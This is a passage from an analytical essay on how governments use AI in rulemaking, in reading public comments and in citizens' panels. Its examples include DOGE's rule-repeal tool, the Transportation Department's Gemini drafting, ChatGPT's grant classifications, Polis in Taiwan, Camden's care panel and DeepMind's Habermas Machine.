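DOGE also allowed very little time for reading. Ascher and Lewis report that it planned 12 minutes of human review for each proposal, enough to read about 2,900 words. At that rate, ten people could have approved the repeal of half of all federal rules in about a year. The housing presentation estimated that staff needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and that the tool would cut this to 2.4 hours. Even 36 hours would allow only 1.3 seconds per comment, enough to read about five words. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks.

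The tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of the housing department's regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot. One department employee said it made several errors.

The deadline passed without the expected surge in proposals, and in early 2026 Ascher and Lewis wrote that the plan's fate was unknown. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether the department had written or repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Caputo counts 3,611 entries for 2025, but the housing department's inventory does not include SweetREX.

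Agencies have saved the time it takes to read public comments by not asking for any. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reported that the administration was repeatedly disregarding notice and comment. In one case, the president loosened water limits on showerheads by executive order and declared that no comment period was necessary.

### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

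In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's LLM, Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the idea. According to meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone."

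More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, though one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter was not very worried about invented facts because he expected staff to catch them. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

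A long draft that an LLM generates in 20 minutes still takes hours to read, and checking its citations takes more time. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) therefore argues that agencies should generate only as much text as people can check. He also argues that an agency shouldn't use an LLM for a task if checking the answer would take as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's claim that the rule fits all of them.

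It is unclear how much of the plan the department has carried out. ProPublica found that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to extend AI rule-writing to other agencies, and one called the department's claim to be leading the way "very much a marketing thing". In July 2026 the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI was making the department's rulemaking "faster, more effective", according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). That month the Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy that bases the amount of oversight on how often and how persistently staff use a system, and with what impact.

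The evidence that agencies use AI to read comments is firmer. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the Department of Transportation was using it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using it to judge whether each commenter supported, opposed or was neutral about a rule. Counts of sentiment or support do little to meet agencies' legal duty to answer significant arguments, regardless of how many people make them.

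### What a judge made of ChatGPT

No court appears to have ruled yet on a regulation that an agency drafted with AI. The nearest case concerns grants. In 2025 two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT the descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about a massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights.

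DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In May 2026 McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the government. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the cancellations the largest mass termination of grants in the endowment's history. She found violations of free speech and equal protection, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT merely provided context. McMahon replied that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

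Officials may therefore find it hard to blame a model for what they told it to do. The prompt also gave the judge unusually direct evidence of what the officials wanted. But she decided the case on constitutional grounds, not on the duty to consider comments, and a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Future officials could also learn to write prompts that reveal less about their aims.

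### Fake comments and real people

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. Several of the marketing firms it hired to recruit supporters fabricated the responses instead. Another 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old student who opposed repeal and used software to submit comments under invented names. James made three of the firms pay more than $4 million in penalties.

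According to the Brennan Center, regulators noticed the fake comments only because hundreds of thousands of them were suspiciously similar. An LLM can word each comment differently, so regulators may not be able to detect fakes this way again.

*Mass, Computer-Generated, & Fraudulent Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of comments that people often call "fake": comments that arrive in unusually large numbers, comments that software wrote, and comments that are fraudulent, such as those that use someone's name without permission. If a nurse asks an LLM to tidy up her account of how a rule affects her ward, her comment is partly computer-written but not fraudulent.

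A 2025 case in California shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. The air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 emails opposing them through CiviClick, an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an item, rejected the proposal by seven votes to five. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report. The company has said that it uses AI to help real people personalise their messages.

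The authority's staff asked a small sample of the people named as senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three knew nothing about them. That is worrying, but with only five replies, the share of all named senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if those who replied were typical. The headline also goes further than the report's evidence. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but nearly 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court.

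Similar platforms were used elsewhere. In North Carolina, a 2025 campaign used CiviClick emails to support a gas pipeline, and in early 2026 another company's platform was used to send letters to the San Francisco Bay Area's air district. None of these campaigns concerned a federal rule.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have agencies label mass comments and would require policies on posting and considering computer-generated ones. Labels would save readers time when thousands of letters are identical, but would help less when an LLM has varied the wording. They might also lead officials to discount people like the nurse.

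If a comment correctly points out that a safety calculation is wrong, the agency has a legal duty to deal with the error, whoever or whatever wrote the comment. A false identity matters more when the comment is about the writer's own experience, or when officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, as the Californian board may have done.

### A moratorium on page 278

Legislators have the same trouble with their own bills. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. One section, on pages 278 and 279, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own laws on AI for ten years. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known about this section and would have voted no if she had.

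Her vote alone would have defeated the bill that morning, although the party's leaders might have found another vote to replace it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

If a page holds about 200 words, reading the bill once would take 14 hours. But Greene only needed someone to tell her about one two-page section. A House committee had published it eleven days before the vote, and 40 state attorneys general had signed a letter opposing it.

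An LLM could do this well. An aide could ask it to list every section that limits the powers of the states, with page numbers, and check the list in a few minutes. This would pass Ascher's test for the sections the LLM lists but not for any it omits, because the aide would have to read the bill to find those.

Caputo makes a much broader case for such tools. He argues that American government has been stuck in a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate railways. New technology calls for expert agencies, but courts, Congress and the public struggle to understand what the experts do. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In response, the law came to require records, reasons and disclosure. Each requirement made some decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower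 and harder to follow.

Caputo says overseers need "scrutability", the ability to understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and to identify who is responsible for it. In the past, greater scrutability required either simpler government or more experts to read the records. He thinks AI could change this by translating technical material, identifying the assumptions a conclusion depends on and letting a congressional office question a huge record at little cost. An office that now reads an agency's summary could ask how a rule's benefits would change if one assumption were wrong.

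He calls scrutability a precondition for accountability, not accountability itself. The budget bill shows why that distinction matters. AI can make page 278 easier to find, but members had little incentive to search for reasons to vote against a bill that their president and party leaders wanted passed quickly. Easier analysis would help most where a member already wants to oversee an agency but lacks the staff. It would also help the people who write the bills, who could use the same tools to make them longer.

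### Do reasons still restrain an agency?

An agency could use one model to draft a rule, another to read the comments and a third to reply to them. It could then publish everything a court normally looks for, including detailed reasons and a reply to every significant comment, even if no official had read more than a summary.

Some critics think courts would object to the models' opacity. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, warns that a judge may be unable to tell how a "black box" reached its result. This worry is strongest when a model supplies evidence, such as a forecast of accidents, because courts already expect agencies to explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models. It is weaker when a model drafts prose, because a judge assesses the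 reasons an agency gives and can read them whether a person or a machine wrote them.

The greater danger is that officials will give reasons that look fine but that nobody has thought about. Courts usually presume that officials did their job and rarely ask what they read. Courts could treat written answers to objections as evidence of thought because writing them took time, and the writer might discover that an objection was right. Bridget Dooling, a law professor whom Ascher quotes, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) cites Tara Aida's argument that the law treats writing as a stand-in for engagement, which no longer works when writing takes little effort.

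The old process was not always thoughtful either. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at the same event as McFerran that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Little is lost if a model does that sorting. More is lost if the agency also tells the model that answers comments to rebut every one, because then nobody in the process is free to agree with a comment. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", though Ascher and Lewis know of no case where a challenger has proved this. They point out that a prompt could rule out any change in a model's position.

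Even an honest process will miss some significant comments. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 comments are significant and that the reading model has a 1 percent chance of missing each of them. The chance that it misses at least one is about 40 percent, and with a 5 percent error rate it is 92 percent. A court can send a rule back over a single unanswered point. Checking 1,000 comments at random would seldom reveal the problem, because the sample would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the 50. Ascher suggests better tests, such as running the model on the comments from an old rule, where staff have already identified the significant ones, or comparing the model's summaries with comments that staff have picked out independently.

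Caputo proposes that judges see such tests. Each agency would add a dossier to the official record with the purpose, test results and versions of every AI system it used. A major change to a model could count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new procedure. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The dossier is a good idea, particularly if it includes the prompts. Outsiders may have to sue even to learn whether an agency used AI, as a student legal group did in October 2025 over the Education Department's rulemaking. Deference to audits is riskier because an audit measures how often a model fails on average, and a model that rarely fails can still fail a particular person whose valid objection the agency had a duty to answer.

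That duty can still restrain an agency when an industry association or a large campaign group is watching. Such an organization's lawyers know which objections they raised, can search the final rule for the answers, and now have LLMs to help find contradictions. An engineer who commented on her own could also search the rule and find that the agency hadn't answered her. But to do anything about it, she would need a lawyer and would have to show a court that the rule harmed her.

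## Citizens' panels assisted by AI in Taiwan and Camden

Americans who comment on a federal rule have to find the time and expertise themselves. A citizens' panel provides both, but only to the few people chosen by lottery. Organisers in Taiwan and the London borough of Camden therefore had many people answer briefly online before a small group spent hours hearing experts and talking to one another. Software was supposed to make both stages cheaper.

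A small panel can spend more time in total than a much larger group of residents. In Camden, about 1,200 residents spent an average of 11 minutes each on the opening exercise, or 220 hours in total. The 30 panel members who stayed to the end had 12 hours of sessions each in the last phase alone, or 360 hours in total. The larger group can raise concerns that 30 people would never think of, but only the panel has time to weigh those concerns against each other.

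### How Polis finds agreement

Taiwan's best-known tool for the crowd stage is Polis, an open-source program that maps a large group's opinions. Participants read short statements submitted by others and mark each one agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone, so two people can't take over the discussion by arguing.

Polis turns the votes into a table, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. An imaginary one about electric scooters might look like this:

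| | Ban scooters | Allow them everywhere | Fine riders who use pavements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A real table may have thousands of rows and hundreds of columns, with gaps where people haven't voted. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. With 200 statements, each person is a point in 200 dimensions, too many to draw. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the points are most spread out, and plots everyone on a flat map along those directions. Ana and Ben voted identically, so they share a spot. Carla and Dev are close together on the other side.

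The program then groups people into clusters. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

Finally, Polis estimates what share of each cluster agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together:

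score = Π (1 + A_g) / (2 + N_g)

*A_g* is the number of people in cluster *g* who agreed, and *N_g* is the number who voted, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing a share of 0 or 100 percent. Fining riders scores 3/4 × 2/4, or 0.38, while a ban scores 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.19.

This can pick a different winner than a majority vote would. Suppose one cluster has 800 people and the other has 200. If 95 percent of the large cluster and 10 percent of the small one like a statement, it has 78 percent support overall but scores only about 0.10. A statement that 70 percent of each cluster likes has 70 percent support overall but scores about 0.49. A campaign therefore can't push its statement to the top just by recruiting more people who already agree with it.

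The method rewards vague statements such as "roads should be safe", because hardly anyone in any cluster will object to them. The flat map also discards most of the detail in the votes and can show only the opinions of people who took part.

### Uber and vTaiwan

In spring 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China, in a protest that became known as the Sunflower Movement. Afterwards, a government minister asked g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, for a better way to discuss new laws with the public. The volunteers created vTaiwan, which combined online discussion with meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

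Its most famous case was Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers in private cars without taxi licences. In 2015 vTaiwan took the issue to Polis, where participants split into camps for and against Uber. As they added statements to win over the other camp, some drew support from both. One of the most popular was that the government should use the dispute to make taxi companies improve their service. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed the points of agreement at a meeting that anyone could watch online.

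The government later created a new kind of licensed taxi that could work through apps. Polis had helped to define a compromise, which the government enforced partly through fines. Uber left Taiwan in February 2017, after the government had sharply raised fines for unlicensed services, and returned two months later using licensed rental companies.

No law obliged the government to take a question to vTaiwan or to act on the answer. vTaiwan's organisers said in 2018 that most of the about two dozen issues it had handled had led to some government action, but officials could choose issues on which they already wanted help. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start vTaiwan, thought its main flaw was that the government had no duty to listen.

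### An afternoon on information integrity

In 2024, Taiwan added a lottery for choosing participants. On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon to discuss what large internet platforms should do about false information, including deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI). According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers from its official number, 111, and got 1,760 valid replies (0.9 percent). The organisers then selected people to match the population by sex, age and region.

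The event was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, 12 of them for people who worked in digital jobs. They had a briefing booklet and two short videos, and each group chose two questions for a panel of experts.

AI had a modest role. The platform, which Stanford University researchers helped develop, gave people turns to speak, limited their time, encouraged quiet members, checked for abusive language and produced live transcripts. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, said "AI only facilitates", and an idea advanced only if its author convinced the other nine people at the table.

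Tang also called the group "statistically the same as the wider polity". That is true at best for the characteristics the organisers matched. About 88 percent of participants had at least a college education. Some 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly half. So an assembly about online deception included few of the people who spend the least time online.

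The ministry's figures for the participants' answers, in percent, include these:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| The government should have primary responsibility for it | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| The government should impose substantial fines for AI misuse that harms it | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards | 90.4 | 83.5 |
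| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1 | 55.6 |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the best sign that people were thinking. They may have heard that disclosure helps those who want to trick the algorithms, or that few users could understand what was disclosed. Support for other proposals was so high at the start that discussion could hardly have raised it.

The first two rows show that the survey did not settle the organisers' question of whether Taiwan should strengthen self-regulation by the platforms or supervision by the government. At least 71 percent of participants must have agreed with both statements, so they gave "primary" responsibility to two different bodies. A minister could have cited the result in support of either approach.

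Some of the written recommendations were firmer. Participants suggested strict standards with penalties, a system for certifying and rating AI products, public criteria for evaluating them, and a role for citizens as well as experts in making the rules.

### Did the panel shape the anti-fraud law?

Less than four months later, on 12 July, Taiwan's legislature passed a fraud prevention act (Chung 2024). Among other things, it regulates online advertising, where scammers had been using deepfakes of celebrities. Tang has since presented the assembly as a response to "scammer and fraudulent ads online". In other talks, Tang has credited participants with ideas such as requiring digital signatures on advertisements and making platforms compensate people for losses when unsigned ads deceive them.

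The records from 2024 describe a deliberation about using AI to improve information integrity, not about scam advertisements. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four discussion topics, and none mentions fraud or advertising. No proposal in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' published survey results concerns advertising. The ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* comes closest, mentioning "false and fraudulent information" in one of three outcomes. Some discussion groups may well have talked about scam advertisements, and the transcripts would show whether they did.

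The timing also makes it unlikely that the law originated with the panel. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the government had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and updated it in May 2023. The ministry also lists five laws that the government had recently amended to fight fraud, including the law on investment advice, which had covered investment advertisements on online platforms since 2023. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) reports that official priorities shifted fundamentally towards fraud in 2022. The cabinet approved the draft act on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly.

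The cabinet's package required platforms to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or risk fines and suspension, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). This overlaps with what participants had supported, which was fines and suspensions for misuse of AI. But nearly 90 percent had supported those fines before they discussed anything, so the government could have learned of that support from an ordinary poll.

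Good evidence that the assembly influenced the act would be a draft from before 23 March without a particular clause, a later draft with it, and a note attributing the change to the assembly. The ministry's report identifies no such clause. It says that public feedback "aligns with" the draft act, which does not claim that the feedback changed it. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, lists changes in participants' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the event's impact, but no change in policy.

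The assembly more clearly influenced a meeting on 17 April, where officials raised participants' concerns with international technology companies. The companies described their tools for detecting AI-generated content and were positive about letting a government centre evaluate their language models.

The panel most likely gave officials more confidence in a law they were already writing. The ministry said the panel gave "a representative basis for the legitimacy of national governance", and participants' trust in the ministry rose by nine percentage points. Calling this procedural legitimation would go too far, because the ministry did not claim in its report that the panel had written the law. Accounts that present the act as a direct result of the panel come closer to procedural legitimation. The legislature passed the act "without much debate", according to a commentary in the Taipei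 Times (2024).

### Adult social care in Camden

Camden's panel discussed help for adults who are old, ill or disabled. The council was the first to try Waves, a method from the think tank Demos. New Local, another think tank on the project, says Waves is meant to make it "easier, cheaper and quicker" for councils to bring residents together. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) frankly describes the trial's four phases.

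Phase 1 ran from 22 September to 26 October 2025. Over 1,200 residents used the survey platform Remesh to say what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They submitted 2,235 priorities, which the council's staff grouped into ten themes. About 59 percent of participants had never taken part in a council decision, and two-thirds were women.

For phase 2, the Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, selected 50 people from the nearly 800 participants who had volunteered to continue. Of these, 41 attended three online sessions and received the London Living Wage. They heard from experts and ranked the ten themes, putting "choice and control" first. They also suggested 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71.

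During phase 3, in January and February 2026, the council published a summary and asked all residents what the panel should consider next. It received 564 complete responses. Thirty panel members then returned for phase 4 and finished on 11 March.

### Silence in the audio rooms

Part of phase 2 took place on PSi, a platform where small groups talk without video and vote on ideas, and the most popular ideas go on to new groups. PSi was supposed to run the discussions with few human facilitators. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that when the organisers listened in, some groups at first sat in silence. They improved with practice, and between 83 and 93 percent of participants felt they had opportunities to speak. But one participant described two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous, and several people thought that discussions of 10 to 15 minutes were too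 long. With a trained facilitator, conversations rarely run out that quickly.

Hiding people's faces didn't seem to help them speak up either. Several participants said they would have preferred to see each other, and Demos concluded that starting with video was crucial because it let them remember who was talking.

Voting on PSi was worse suited to a long list. The panel had four ten-minute rounds for its 71 ideas, which would have given a group 34 seconds per idea if it tried to cover them all. So each group saw only some of the ideas, and those with the fewest votes dropped out after every round. The council now says the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor" and came too early, before anyone had checked which ideas were feasible or already in place.

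The other tools also contributed little. Remesh can predict how residents would vote on statements they haven't seen, but the council didn't use these predictions because it had unresolved technical questions for the company. Panel members made very little use of KnowMore, a chatbot CASM Technology built to answer their questions from a fixed set of documents. Some said they had no time for it, and others didn't think of it. For phase 4 the council dropped PSi and KnowMore and held the sessions on Zoom.

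Demos still concludes that AI can help scale up deliberation, but Camden's trial is weak evidence for that. The trial shows that a council can reach many new people online and that a paid panel will work hard on a dull-sounding subject, but these results were due mostly to leaflets, community groups, staff and video calls rather than AI. The £31,500 delivery budget doesn't show that the method is cheap either, because it leaves out staff time, reporting and evaluation.

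### What the council did with the answers

The panel produced 28 "expectations" for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the national government. For example, it expected the council to give people earlier and simpler information about care and to involve residents in choosing care providers, and it expected the government to fund care fairly. Members had decided that 73 percent support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets received between 83 and 97 percent.

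Most people can support fair funding as long as nobody says how much it will cost or who will pay. Camden Council's impact report, *We Care* (2026), acknowledges that some groups ran out of time to resolve the tensions between them. The top idea in the phase 2 vote was more specific than fair funding. It called for the council to employ more care staff directly instead of paying outside firms, but it is not among the seven headings for the council in the final list. The panel may have changed its mind after learning about costs, since the council says the early ideas were "gently challenged". But the report doesn't follow the idea from one phase to the next, so a resident who voted for it can't find out why it disappeared.

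The cabinet, made up of the borough's leading councillors, considered the results on 6 July 2026. According to the resolution in opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026), the cabinet noted the findings, agreed to promote them nationally and recommended a debate in the full council. The officials' paper, Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), states that it "does not seek a formal decision" and puts the immediate cost at about £3,500. Under its timetable, work on better information would begin in summer 2026, participants would meet again in the autumn to hear what had happened, and the findings would inform a new care strategy in 2027. The council also promised to send the findings to a national commission on social care.

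That is a better response than many consultations get, and the promise to report back gives participants something to hold the council to. But according to the same paper, the council already does most of what the panel suggested, and the project gave existing concerns "a wider democratic mandate". It is easy for a council to welcome ideas it already agrees with, so the 2027 strategy will be a better test, particularly if it funds something that wasn't already in the council's plans.

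### A million people in groups of ten

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has much larger ambitions for such panels. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argued that assemblies chosen by lot, whose members change regularly, could do much of the work of elected legislatures. She has since proposed using AI to let large numbers of people deliberate, in many assemblies that meet in parallel and share their arguments. Software would translate, facilitate discussions, check facts and group similar views.

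This would solve Dahl's problem of speaking time. If a million people met in 100,000 groups of ten for two hours, each person could talk for twelve minutes. But at 150 words a minute, they would produce about 1.8 billion words. Someone reading eight hours a day, every day, would need 43 years to read them all.

The groups could pass ideas on through people instead. If a million people each brought one idea to a table of ten, and each table sent its best idea to a new table of ten, six rounds would leave one idea. An idea with a three-in-four chance of winning at each table would have an 18 percent chance of surviving all six rounds, unless people at several tables had proposed it. An unusual but correct objection would probably lose in the first round.

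Otherwise an LLM has to combine the discussions, and it may well drop the same objection. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, wants people to be able to see how the software classified what they said and flag mistakes. This is feasible even for a million people, because each checks only one entry. It would catch misreadings, but not the omission of smaller categories from the summary after everyone had been classified correctly.

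Researchers have suggested at least eleven uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, and Taiwan and Camden tested only a few of them. Landemore's supporters can introduce these uses gradually.

| Stage | Suggested uses of AI | Experience in Taiwan and Camden |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | Translation | Camden reported limitations |
| Planning | Grouping the public's suggestions for the agenda | Camden's staff grouped the priorities |
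| Learning | Simplifying documents, suggesting questions for experts, answering members' questions | Camden's panel hardly used its chatbot |
| Discussion | Facilitating, measuring the quality of debate, arguing the opposing side, combining several groups' results, drafting common statements | Taiwan's platform managed turns; Camden returned to human facilitators |
| Follow-up | Explaining the results to the public | Neither reported using AI for this |

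Panels can most safely start by using AI to translate and to simplify documents, because people can check the output and members still argue for themselves. Having a model draft common statements gives it much more influence over what the group appears to think.

Weinberg's main worry is that public bodies lack the staff, purchasing rules and legal powers to supervise any of these tools. Camden was fairly well prepared, with risk assessments and an ethics board, but Demos selected the technology and was responsible for it. The council found out during the panel's sessions that PSi didn't suit the panel. It now says it would look for open-source tools that users have already tested.

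### Values for citizens, incidents for experts

Panels could also oversee the algorithms that governments use. In Amsterdam, for example, a panel chosen by lot could have decided before the pilot which measure of fairness the welfare model should meet. It could then have examined the results every few months. The panel would have needed the right to see the city's data, its own adviser to explain it, and a rule requiring the alderman to respond.

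Two citizens' juries in England in 2019 give some idea of how well people handle such questions. Over five days, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry compared more accurate systems that couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The jurors didn't need to know how to build the systems to judge that an explanation matters more to a rejected job applicant than to a stroke patient.

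This supports having assemblies settle values and acceptable risks while experts deal with technical incidents. Suppose a panel decides that no more than one in three applicants marked for investigation should turn out to have done nothing wrong. Statisticians can then work out the score at which the model should mark someone. But if a software update makes the model mark everyone, engineers have to switch it off immediately, without waiting the months it takes to recruit an assembly.

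The arrangement is weak because the panel relies on experts to describe the risks. If nobody tells the panel that an investigation can delay someone's rent money, it may accept too many investigations. An incident can also expose a value that everyone had overlooked, so the engineers should report serious incidents to the panel, or to the next one, which can then change the limit. Members also need to be able to call witnesses whom the officials didn't choose.

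### Who chooses the question?

Organisers shape a panel's conclusions before the members meet. Three of the four topics in Taiwan began "How should large platforms use AI", which left little room to argue that platforms should use less of it. In Camden, the panel discussed adult social care, and the councillor in charge of that service chaired the board that reviewed the content of the sessions, though she may have done so fairly.

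A government can also choose which recommendations to follow. The best-known example is France's climate convention, which President Emmanuel Macron called after the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. He asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations.

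He rejected three proposals straight away, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers weakened many others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In 2021 the news site Reporterre counted 10 percent of the proposals as adopted intact, 37 percent as modified or weakened, and 53 percent as rejected. The government, which also counted partly adopted proposals in its favour, claimed much better results. The convention's members met to judge the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

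Even so, the convention probably changed more than either Taiwan's assembly or Camden's panel, because it made specific proposals that people could compare with the law. It is easier to check whether a minister has followed a proposal about four-hour train journeys than whether they have met an expectation that funding be fair.

Macron's promise was also flawed because Parliament had not agreed to it, and elected members could reasonably object to passing laws that 150 unelected people had drafted. Lafont's objection to blind deference applies here too. A duty to answer avoids both problems because elected members still make the decision but must explain it.

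The German-speaking region of Belgium has had such a rule since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, selects topics and convenes assemblies of up to 50 people. Members of the regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public, give reasons if they reject any, and later report on what they have done. The region has fewer than 80,000 people, so its parliament has fewer recommendations to answer than a national one would.

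### Parties, unions and movements

A duty to give reasons doesn't satisfy critics who think panels weaken the organisations that can force a government to act. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and Nadia Urbinati defend elections and mass participation against proposals to replace them with lotteries. A party can remove a government, a union can strike and a movement can hold mass protests, but a panel's members go home when it finishes. A government under pressure might well prefer dealing with 150 strangers to dealing with an organised opponent, and Macron convened his panel after months of protests.

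The objection is partly right about Camden. The panel there set out what it expected of paid care workers, including good English, regular appraisals and spot checks by supervisors. The process report names six experts who spoke to the panel and the outside members of the board that reviewed its sessions, and identifies none of them as a union representative. The panel did ask for better pay, and some members may have been care workers. But a union could have bargained over the appraisals and the pay together, and would still be there when the council wrote its next contract.

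Panels don't have to replace such organisations. vTaiwan came out of a mass protest, and one Camden panel member went on to campaign for free public transport for care workers. The strongest example is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on most abortions, after decades of campaigning by the women's movement. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, parties and campaigners argued over them, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66 percent to 34. The assembly had shown cautious politicians that ordinary people could support the change once they had heard the evidence, but people outside the assembly could still vote against it.

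## The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts common ground

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and several universities built the Habermas Machine to draft a statement that the members of a divided group could all endorse. In Taiwan and Camden, by contrast, software managed turns and counted votes, but people wrote the conclusions. The researchers named the machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who, in their summary, held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

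*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and its tests, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers collected the data in 2023 using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, so the results apply to a model that is now several generations old.

### From five opinions to one statement

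Participants worked online in groups of up to five and usually discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
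3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks the top one.
6. Each person privately writes a criticism of it.
7. The system drafts and selects new statements, using the criticisms as well as the original opinions. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

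Polis, by comparison, can find agreement only on statements that participants have written themselves.

The second model gives each statement a score for each person, based on what she wrote. If statements *s* and *t* have scores *r(s)* and *r(t)*, the probability that she prefers *s* is

P = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t))

With scores of 2 and 1, she would prefer *s* with a probability of about 73 percent. The researchers fitted the model to the rankings of earlier participants.

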